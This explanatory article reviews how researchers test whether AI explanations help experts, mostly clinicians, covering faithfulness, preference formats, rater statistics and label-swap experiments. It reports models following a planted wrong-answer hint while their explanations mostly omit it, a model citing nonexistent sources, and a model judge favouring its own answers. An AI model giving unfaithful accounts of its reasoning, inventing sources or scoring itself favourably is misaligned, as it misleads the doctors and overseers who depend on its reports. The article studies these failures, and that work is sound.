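# Testing whether AI explanations help experts: preference studies, blinding and agreement between raters

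## What it means for an explanation to help an expert

AI systems advise doctors, fraud analysts and other specialists on individual cases. Many also show an explanation, which in this field means whatever the system presents to the user as the reason for its output. Researchers test explanations by asking specialists to rate them or by measuring the decisions specialists make with them. The main question here is whether a specialist's liking for an explanation predicts a better decision, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

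Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Software flags pneumonia on his chest X-ray and gives a reason, such as a red patch over the lower right lung or a sentence describing a hazy area there. The doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics or look for something else. The explanation helps if the doctor makes a better decision with it than with the diagnosis alone.

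### The forms an explanation takes

An AI explanation for an image is usually a heat map (or saliency map), a colour overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, treat the heat map as the prototype of a clinical AI explanation. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the model's score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, to compute how strongly the score depends on each cell of a coarse grid inside the network, then stretches the grid over the image. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested a chest X-ray system with 85 doctors and medical students. Its grid was seven cells by seven, so each cell covered about a fiftieth of the image.

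When the input is a list of values, feature attribution gives each value a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, a popular method, uses a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings. It averages how much the prediction changes when adding a value to each possible combination of the others. The scores add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted risk is 10% and the patient's is 35%, the 25 points might split into 12 for low oxygen, 9 for fever and 4 for age.

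A system can also search its archive for old films that are close to the new one in the model's internal coding, and show them with their diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as an oxygen level of 97 instead of 89. The software finds this change by trying altered versions of the case. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 clinical evaluations and found that over 80% used methods that analyse an already trained model, typically SHAP and Grad-CAM.

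Written reasons depend on how the model that generates them was trained. Kayser and colleagues' model predicted a finding and then wrote a sentence to go with it, in a style learned from real radiology reports. Such a model produces an argument for pneumonia whenever it predicts pneumonia, even if the prediction is wrong. Other systems write out several steps of reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that first learns to imitate radiologists' step-by-step reasoning and is then trained with an automatic reward based on a list of abnormalities. This reward depends directly on the findings and only indirectly on the steps that lead to them.

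### Five things a study can measure

When researchers report that an explanation "helped", they may have measured any of these:

| Outcome | What the researcher records in the X-ray case |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation the doctor picks as the better one |
| Perceived usefulness | How helpful the doctor says the explanation was, often on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Ability to predict the model | Whether the doctor can tell from the explanation what the AI will output |
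| Decision accuracy | How often the doctor's final reading is right |
| Over-reliance | How often the doctor follows the AI when it is wrong |

A well-written sentence about a hazy lung could score highly on preference and perceived usefulness because it reads like a colleague's report. But when the AI is wrong, the same sentence may persuade the doctor to treat the patient for pneumonia he doesn't have and miss his heart failure. Nobody would choose a heat map with its red patch on the man's shoulder, but seeing it would warn the doctor not to trust the AI's diagnosis.

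*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of five explanation methods on text and tables, in which users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them anticipate the model's outputs. Anticipating a model's outputs is also different from making decisions with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed lay people photographs of meals and asked about their fat content. A simulated AI, which was right three times in four, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Of the people who only had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the similar meals, but 63% of those who had to judge the meal themselves preferred the ingredient lists, which they also trusted more. Overall accuracy did not differ between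 the two forms, but when the AI was wrong, people answered 63% of questions correctly with the similar meals and 48% with the lists they preferred. These were 65 lay people judging meals, so the result can't settle what radiologists do, but it shows why a study that measures only preference could recommend the wrong explanation.

An explanation can also improve a doctor's decision accuracy while increasing over-reliance. In a hypothetical test with yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 70 of 100 films. A doctor who sees only its advice accepts 80% of the right calls and 40% of the wrong ones, and so gets 74 films right (56 by accepting right calls and 18 by rejecting wrong ones). Adding a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90% of the right calls and 55% of the wrong ones. The doctor's score rises to 76.5, even though over-reliance has risen by 15 points. If the AI were right on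 only half the films, the same explanation would lower the score from 70 to 67.5. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the share of wrong advice in the test.

Asking doctors how much they trust the system would not reveal any of this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, a general attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that varies from case to case. They also define the opposite failure, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice.

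### Plausible, faithful, correct

The outcomes above describe users, but explanations also have properties of their own, which writers on the subject often confuse with one another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, which is how far the clinical facts in the explanation are true, whatever the model's internal process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a similar warning from Camburu, one of Kayser's co-authors, that a sound argument about the task is separate from how the model reached its decision.

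Suppose the X-ray model has learned to react to a marker in the corner of the film. The hospital's portable scanner leaves that marker, and staff use the scanner on patients too ill to stand, many of whom have pneumonia. The model's written explanation mentions a hazy area in the right lower lung. If the hazy area is there, the explanation is plausible and correct, but it is unfaithful because the model was reacting to the marker. A heat map highlighting the marker would be faithful. No doctor would find it convincing as evidence of pneumonia, but it would be more useful than the written explanation because it would show what the model was relying on. An explanation can also be correct when the advice is wrong. For example, the lung may really be hazy, but because of fluid from a failing heart rather than pneumonia.

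An expert can judge whether an explanation of an X-ray is correct by checking it against the film. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists score written reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written it. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, reasoning by human radiologists averaged 4.88, against 4.19 for GPT-5.2 and 3.83 for Claude Opus 4.5. The radiologists could catch errors such as a catheter that wasn't there or an opacity placed in the wrong lung.

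An expert cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because nothing on the screen shows the model's computation. Sharma and colleagues note that leading vision models can score well on benchmarks without any image, so a true sentence about a lung does not prove that the model used the image. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) makes the related complaint that text alone gives readers little way to trace a conclusion back to the image. Jacovi and Goldberg make the strongest claim, that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. This may be slightly overstated, because a radiologist who crops out the marker and sees the output change has learned something about faithfulness. But that is an experiment on the model, and expertise in radiology adds little to it.

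*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), using 100 medical exam questions. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. That figure probably understates the steps' influence, because when a question contains three clues to the same disease, a model can still reach the same answer without one of them.

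The results of their other test are harder to dismiss. When they added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A physician reading an explanation that omitted the hint could not have known from it that the hint had influenced the answer.

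Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians rate the models' replies to patients' questions on qualities such as logical consistency and medical accuracy. They describe these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition the ratings measure correctness and plausibility. A correct answer doesn't indicate that its explanation is faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which covers 150 exam questions, reports that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

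An explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it. That might be good enough for a doctor's patient, but not for a judge who takes an explanation as the real ground for a prediction about reoffending (Jacovi and Goldberg's own example), or for a hospital that wants to know whether the model will still work on a new scanner.

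### Who takes the test, and what the comparison is

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people, often lay people, and simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change for the output to change.
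- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation uses, ideally after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

A study that asks senior radiologists to choose the better of two heat maps sits nearer the middle level than the top, because choosing between heat maps is not a radiologist's job. There is little evidence from the top level. Gambetti and colleagues found that clinical evaluations typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, in any field, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and only two of them recruited people with experience of the domain or of AI.

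Whoever the participants are, some of them need to see the same AI advice without an explanation. In the food experiment, people got 46% of answers right with no AI, 68% with advice alone, and 74% with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, researchers would have attributed the full 28-point gain to the explanation, when advice alone accounted for 22 points. The estimate of the remaining six points comes from a comparison group of just 19 people, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

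Whether an explanation helps an expert may also depend on what they are expert in. An arrow on a chest X-ray may add nothing for a radiologist but help an emergency physician, who is an expert in medicine but not in reading X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists, whom they call task experts, with 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. Everyone reviewed eight cases with correct advice, and half the cases also had arrows on the X-ray. The experiment also varied the stated source of the advice. The arrows improved diagnostic accuracy by 5.7% among the non-radiologists and by 3.4% among the radiologists, but only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant.

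This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than the paper's title suggests. The analysis did not test whether the two gains differed, and the radiologists had little room to improve because they were already right about nine times in ten. Also, all the advice was correct, so a doctor who agreed with it was automatically right. The arrows would have produced the same gain if they had only made doctors more likely to agree with the advice.

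## How experts' preferences are collected, and what they show

Asking experts what they think of an explanation is quicker and cheaper than measuring the decisions they make with it, but the result depends on how researchers ask. In 2026, two teams had doctors judge answers from medical AI tools without telling them which tool had produced each answer. One team had doctors score answers one at a time, the other had them choose between two, and the teams' rankings contradicted each other.

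In both studies, the doctors judged whole answers to medical questions, not explanations of an AI's prediction. Researchers use the same methods to compare answers and explanations, but the results mean different things. A doctor who picks the more accurate of two answers has picked better advice, but two explanations give reasons for the same advice, which may be wrong whichever one the doctor prefers.

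### What each format asks of the rater

On a rating scale, an expert grades one item at a time. A researcher might ask a doctor to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they agree that a heat map helped with the case. Because each item gets its own grade, the results can show that every explanation in the study was poor. But experts use scales differently, so one radiologist's 4 may be another's 5. And if most of the explanations are decent, the grades bunch at the top, which hides the differences between the explanations.

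In a pairwise preference study, the expert sees two items together and picks the better one. How strict the expert is in general doesn't matter, and even a slight difference can decide the choice. But the choice doesn't show whether either item is good. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that partly addresses this by letting clinicians reject both answers. They type in their own question, read answers from two randomly chosen models, and pick A, B, "tie" or "neither".

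In a full ranking, the expert puts three or more items in order. Ranking three explanations yields three pairwise preferences and ranking six yields 15, but these preferences aren't independent, because an expert who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Experts may also struggle to keep six explanations in mind at once.

In any of these formats, researchers can ask raters to judge accuracy, completeness and clarity separately instead of asking which explanation is better overall. Separate ratings can show that one explanation is clearer but less accurate than another. This works only if raters judge each quality independently, and a doctor who likes an explanation may score it higher on all of them.

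### Ties, order and repeated ratings

A tie can change the headline figure a great deal. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had doctors compare answers from OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool built for clinicians, with answers from general-purpose models. On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. They called the other 40.3% about equal. There are at least three ways to report this:

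| Treatment of ties | Result for OpenEvidence |
|---|---|
| Drop them | Wins 75% of comparisons |
| Count each as half a win | Wins 65% of comparisons |
| Subtract losses from wins and divide by all comparisons | Leads by 30 percentage points |

Feng and colleagues use the last method, which they call the win difference. Without a tie option, doctors would have had to choose in those 40% of cases, and those who saw no difference in accuracy might have chosen by appearance.

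Raters may also favour whichever item they read first, so researchers show the items in random order. This leaves the bias in each judgement but spreads it evenly over the items.

Repeated ratings can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 11 doctors each compare the same 20 pairs of explanations, giving 220 judgements. Judgements of the same pair tend to be similar, because one explanation may be plainly better. If the correlation between two doctors' judgements of a pair is 0.3, the 220 judgements carry only as much information as 220 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 55 independent ones. A researcher who ignored this would report a margin of error half as wide as it should be. Judgements by the same doctor also tend to be similar, since a doctor who likes short texts will keep choosing them.

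A mixed model deals with both kinds of resemblance at once. It treats each judgement as the sum of three parts:

log-odds of preferring A = overall preference + this rater's leaning + this pair's leaning

The software estimates how much preferences vary from rater to rater and from pair to pair, and widens the margin of error around the overall preference accordingly.

A clustered bootstrap serves a similar purpose through repeated resampling. The computer draws 20 pairs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping all 11 judgements of each pair together. It recalculates the preference rate, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the result might change with new cases. To see how much it might change with new doctors, the computer can draw doctors instead, each with all their judgements. Feng and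 colleagues resampled pairs in their main analysis and doctors as a check.

### Turning choices into scores

When experts compare many items two at a time, researchers need a way to combine the choices into one ranking. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then:

P(A preferred to B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

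Suppose doctors reviewing explanations of a pneumonia prediction choose a written explanation over a heat map 75% of the time, and the heat map over a set of similar old films 60% of the time. Strengths of 4.5 for the written explanation, 1.5 for the heat map and 1 for the old films fit these results, since 4.5 / 6 = 75% and 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. The model then predicts that doctors will choose the written explanation over the old films 4.5 / 5.5 = 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

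In practice the percentages never fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025) describes this as a logistic regression in which each comparison is one row of data, with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other model. The Elo system, from chess, instead updates the two models' scores after each comparison, so its results depend partly on the order of the comparisons. On MedArena the two methods gave almost the same ratings (a correlation of 0.95).

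The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties. The Davidson model, which Feng and colleagues used for an exploratory ranking, adds ties as a third outcome that becomes more likely as the two strengths get closer. A deeper limitation is that both models assume one ranking for all raters. If emergency physicians favour one kind of explanation and radiologists another, either model will produce an average ranking that may suit neither group.

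### Med-PaLM 2: a worked example

Google announced Med-PaLM 2, a language model trained further on medical questions, in March 2023. The model is now several generations old, but its evaluation is still instructive because it judged the same system by single ratings, pairwise preferences, rankings and separate axes. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with doctors' answers.

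The main test used 1,066 questions of the kind that people type into a search engine. The doctors who wrote the human answers had no time limit and could consult reference works. They were told to write for a layperson of average reading ability, without any particular patient or clinic in mind. The raters came from a pool of 15 other doctors in the United States, Britain and India. Three of the 15 had written answers for the earlier project, but none rated their own.

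For each question, a rater saw the two answers in random order, without knowing their sources, and chose one or declared a tie on each of nine axes. The wording for one axis was "Which answer better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community?" The other axes covered reading comprehension, recall of knowledge, reasoning, omissions, content that should not be there, demographic bias, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

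Raters favoured the model on eight of the nine axes. On medical consensus, for example, they chose its answer 72.9% of the time. The doctors' answers did better on the ninth axis, where raters judged which answer contained more content that it shouldn't, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant". This result is hard to interpret because a harmless digression about diet would count against an answer in the same way as a wrong drug dose, although only the wrong dose could hurt a patient.

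The published intervals are also too narrow, because they don't allow for the possibility that 15 other doctors would have had different preferences. Singhal and colleagues used a bootstrap clustered by answer, but the main comparison has only one rating per question, so the clustering changes nothing there. If the raters shared the work evenly, each of the 15 made about 70 of the judgements. With results as lopsided as 72.9%, the extra uncertainty probably doesn't change the direction of the finding.

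#### The same answers, rated one at a time

Before the pairwise test, three doctors rated each answer to 140 of the questions separately, on 12 axes. The model's answers and the doctors' answers received roughly comparable ratings. No difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of axes tested, and Singhal and colleagues say the analysis lacked the power to detect differences of the size they saw.

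The change comes partly from the pairwise format and partly from sample size, since the pairwise test had more than seven times as many questions. A rater who gives two answers the top grade for safety records no difference between them, but may still think one is safer when seeing them side by side. Doctors may find nearly all the answers acceptable and still prefer the model's answer most of the time, so a preference rate of 73% doesn't mean that the losing answers were bad.

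#### The bedside pilot

The third test was closer to clinical work because it used questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service in 2017 and 2018 about the care of their patients. Three clinicians with no access to the model picked 20 of these questions. A specialist, a generalist and Med-PaLM 2, now with access to web search, each answered every question. Other doctors ranked the three answers by usefulness, again without knowing the sources.

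Eleven generalists but only one specialist ranked the answers to each question. The specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while the generalists liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

The 65% figure is widely cited because it is in the paper's abstract, but with one specialist per question it amounts to about 13 choices against 7. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 runs from 41% to 85%, so the specialists could easily have had no real preference. The same specialists judged whether each answer contained errors serious enough to harm a patient. They found no such errors in 17 of the model's 20 answers and 19 of the generalists' 20. This difference is far too small to show that the model was more dangerous, but a more useful answer is not necessarily a safer one.

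### Did the raters just prefer longer answers?

On the 140-question set, the median answer from Med-PaLM 2 was 794 characters long, compared with 337.5 for the doctors. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have helped the model. The results across the nine axes are consistent with this, since an answer more than twice as long will usually omit less and contain more that doesn't belong. Length explains the result on medical consensus less well, although a longer answer does give a rater more familiar statements to recognise.

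Length also seems to matter for explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) covers explanations of why software recommended an item to a user. The explanations' word count had a correlation of 0.458 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Researchers can control for length in several ways, and each has a cost.

The most direct method is to equalise the texts before anyone rates them. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five doctors at an Israeli hospital submit 25 real dilemmas from their own patients. For each one, the doctor received three answers from AI systems and one that a trained researcher had written without AI, all matched in length, layout and style. The doctors rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, clarity and new information, and the overall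 scores were similar. So the large AI advantage in the Med-PaLM 2 study didn't appear here. This difference can't all be attributed to matching the length, because the questions, models and human writers were different too, and five raters are very few. Matching also puts a system that could usefully say more at a disadvantage.

Another method is to leave the answers unchanged and split the results by which answer was longer. When Feng and colleagues did this, each of the four AI systems won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its own answer was longer. Judgements of source quality depended much less on length. GPT-5.5, which came last overall, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so length may partly explain its poor result. The other three systems wrote answers of similar length, so length can't easily explain why OpenEvidence beat the other two.

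The third method adds length to the Bradley-Terry model. In its logarithmic form, the model becomes:

log-odds of preferring A = (score of A − score of B) + weight × (difference in length)

A statistical model that ranks AI models from raters' preferences can include a term for answer length. A large weight on that term means that length sways raters, and the AI models' scores are adjusted for its effect. On MedArena, the preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and the rejected ones 3,804. When Wu and colleagues added terms for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, they found that bold text raised an answer's chance of being preferred and lists lowered it. The weight for length was small and not statistically significant. The ranking of AI models barely changed, although the top model dropped to third.

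Wu and colleagues conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of length from the effects of formatting, and the confidence interval for length still includes a moderate effect. Adjusting for length can also remove part of what makes an answer better, such as a drug interaction that the shorter answer missed. When clinicians on the site gave reasons for a choice, about a third mentioned depth and detail.

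The clearest test of whether length affects experts' preferences would give them two versions of an explanation with the same facts, one of them padded. Any preference would then come from length alone. Researchers would also want to set a realistic time limit. Raters in a survey can spend several minutes on a text that an emergency physician would have to read in seconds, so they get the benefits of a long explanation without the delay it would cause in practice.

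### Two blinded comparisons from 2026, with opposite results

Feng and colleagues ran a much larger expert comparison with newer models. In it, 149 practising US doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Each doctor saw only questions from their own specialty. The researchers hid the names of the systems, gave all the answers the same formatting, and randomised the order. Two thirds of the doctors saw the text without its citations, because citation style might have revealed which system wrote the answer.

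On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", doctors favoured OpenEvidence on all five axes: accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Its win difference on accuracy was 24.7 points. Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

The other study reached the opposite conclusion. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's report for the German technology site heise online, describes how 12 US doctors scored answers to 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. These doctors didn't know the source of each answer either, but they graded each one on its own, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24.

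Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict, including the rating format, how doctors were matched to specialties, and the source of the questions. Their data give some support to the last reason. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 14.1 when they used questions from HealthBench, a public test set. Clinicians may send each tool the kind of question it handles well, which would give every tool an advantage on its own users' questions.

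Who ran the survey also matters. OpenEvidence collected the data for Feng and colleagues under a plan agreed with the outside researchers, who did the analysis. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these were registered OpenEvidence users, and the lead was smaller but still present among non-users. These details don't show that the result is wrong. But two careful blinded studies with expert raters disagreed about which kind of tool is better, so neither ranking should be read as a general fact about the tools.

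Feng and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the doctors as judges. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judged the same pairs under the same conditions. They generally agreed with the doctors about the best system but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. The average correlation between its rankings and the doctors' was slightly negative.

### When experts compare explanations

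Studies of explanations proper are much smaller. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, worked with ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. The clinicians reviewed real COVID-19 patients from the same hospital, along with a prediction of whether each patient needed admission. Every case came with three explanations in random order:

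- SHAP, the feature attribution method, showed how much each factor had pushed the prediction towards hospital or home.
- AraucanaXAI built a small decision tree around the patient, which works like a set of if-then rules.
- A Bayesian network, which is a separate model that represents factors and the probable links between them, served as its own explanation.

For each explanation, clinicians rated two statements from 1 to 6: that the explanation was intuitively understandable, and that it helped them take a proper decision. They then said whether they agreed with the prediction and picked the most suitable explanation.

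SHAP was the overall favourite, but preferences differed by specialty. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of cases. The emergency physicians chose it in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%, and one of them remarked that AraucanaXAI's decision trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. The Bayesian network came last, but it was also a different model from the one SHAP and AraucanaXAI explained, so its low ratings may not be due entirely to its explanations.

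The most important result is that the clinicians agreed with most of the wrong predictions while saying which explanations helped them decide. Each clinician saw five correct predictions and then five wrong ones, and knew that some would be wrong. On average, they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

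This doesn't prove that the explanations misled them. The study had no comparison in which clinicians saw the AI's prediction without explanations, and they gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, so the errors can't be attributed to any single method. A prediction also counted as "wrong" only because it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those patients were probably borderline. The study does show that a rating of "helps me take a proper decision" is not evidence of a proper decision. The ratings for understanding and for help with decisions mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that clinicians may have treated them as the same question. Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, described above, collected both clinicians' rankings of explanation types and their actual decisions.

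The second study is from outside medicine, and its experts are people with personal experience of disability. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, studied wording that subtly demeans disabled people, such as praise for a blind character who makes coffee. In the first stage, 110 disabled people marked such phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested a correction. The researchers merged their work into one "human" set of notes per story. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced another set for comparison.

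Just over a hundred other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that both came from an AI. They agreed with the two sets equally often at the sentence level, about 72% of the time. The two sets' explanations came out almost exactly even. The human notes did slightly better at identifying phrases, and the AI at correcting them. But when Smith and colleagues asked which annotator people preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human notes and 32.7% had no preference.

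Those percentages correspond to 47, 25 and 35 people. The researchers tested the gap between the first two figures as if they came from separate groups, which overstates the evidence. But in a simple test of 47 choices against 25, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The overall preference is therefore probably real, even though the same people saw no difference between the explanations.

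Participants' comments suggest that they preferred the AI's notes because of how they were presented. They praised these notes as concise, consistent and easy to read, and some found the human notes wordy and poorly matched to their own corrections. The AI's notes had a single author, while the human notes combined several people's comments. GPT-4o drafted the summaries, and the researchers then edited them to restore the participants' exact words, keeping conflicting views instead of choosing between them. Text assembled this way is likely to be wordy and inconsistent even if the original writers explain things well.

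People don't always prefer longer explanations. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred a language model's explanations to an expert's, often because the model's were more concise. Length can make an explanation seem thorough or make it harder to use, depending on the reader and the task.

### What a preference can establish

A preference study can show that a particular group of experts, given particular instructions, found one explanation better than another. This is useful for choosing between two layouts of the same information or discovering that clinicians can't follow a diagram. It can also reveal errors that experts notice. One MedArena user rejected both answers about a microscope image because each model had described features that weren't there, and one had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

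But experts often don't check the answers they rate. Ben Shitrit and colleagues looked up the sources that each AI answer cited and found that 65% of those from OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did not exist. All of OpenEvidence's sources existed. The doctors were about equally satisfied with both, and their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the citations. Newer models may invent fewer sources, but the study still shows that the doctors gave good marks to answers without detecting a fault that a literature search would have revealed.

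Good writing can hide factual errors in the same way. *Writing Better Software Explanations* also describes a study of programming questions in which a language model's answers were often wrong, yet users could still prefer them because they were well written. In the study of recommendations, people most liked the explanations from a version of the system whose statements about the user's tastes and how the software worked could not have been correct. Neither study tested medical experts, who might do better in their own field, but doctors checking a busy screen have the same reasons to trust fluent text.

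Researchers could measure this weakness in a preference study by including explanations with known errors, such as a sentence that puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung, and counting how often experts chose them over correct but clumsier ones. This would show whether experts preferred correct explanations, but not whether the explanations were faithful to the model or whether a doctor who preferred the correct one would treat the patient differently.

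## Experiments that change only the stated source

The studies that compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models hid the source of each answer, because doctors may judge an answer differently if they know an AI wrote it. A label-swap experiment measures how much their judgments change by having everyone judge the same content and varying only the stated source.

Suppose 100 doctors read the same sentence about a hazy area in a patient's lower right lung. The researchers tell 50 of them, picked at random, that an AI wrote the sentence, and tell the other 50 that a radiologist did. The text is identical and the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference in ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the label:

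label effect = average rating under the human label − average rating under the AI label

Researchers call a positive label effect algorithm aversion, or thinking less of advice because a machine produced it. They call a negative one algorithm appreciation. Comparing real AI and human outputs, each correctly labelled, would not isolate the label effect, because the texts would differ too. Some experiments add a group that sees no label, which shows whether the human label raises ratings or the AI label lowers them.

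### Radiologists judge "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson"

The most direct evidence about experts comes from radiology. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each doctor reviewed eight cases online. Each case consisted of a chest X-ray, a short patient history, and advice giving radiological findings and a diagnosis. The findings worked much like a written explanation of the diagnosis.

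Human experts prepared all the advice. Each doctor received accurate advice on six randomly chosen cases and inaccurate advice on two. The inaccurate advice included plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis. Half the doctors read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and half that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included a performance record "on par with experts in the field", so doctors had no factual reason to expect more mistakes from the AI. Each doctor saw only one source, because doctors who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their general views about AI.

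After each case, the doctors answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The quality rating was the average of the four answers. The doctors also accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and gave their own.

| Estimated effect | Radiologists | Other physicians |
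|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate advice, on the quality rating | −1.00 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 (p = 0.002) |
| Human label, on the quality rating | +0.53 (p = 0.001) | +0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Label, on diagnostic accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.183) | Not significant (p = 0.081) |

Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point higher when they thought a colleague, rather than an AI, had written it. This difference was about half as large as the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect advice.

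Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists marked the AI down, and concluded that only radiologists showed this algorithm aversion. But the results don't quite establish that radiologists marked it down more than other doctors did. The label effects in the two groups differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so chance could easily produce the difference.

The label made no significant difference to the diagnoses, but radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. About 28% of radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both.

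A doctor who rejected wrong advice counted as right even if the diagnosis they gave instead was also wrong, so "accuracy" here measures whether doctors accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The estimate of the label's effect on diagnoses is imprecise. For radiologists, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with the odds of a correct response being twice as high under one label as under the other.

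### Why a lower rating need not change the decision

There was no clear sign that the radiologists resisted CHEST-AI's mistakes better than Dr. Johnson's, although they should have if their ratings predicted their decisions. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a clinical decision, that the ratings may not have reflected the doctors' real attitudes, or that the doctors may have given the answers they thought were expected.

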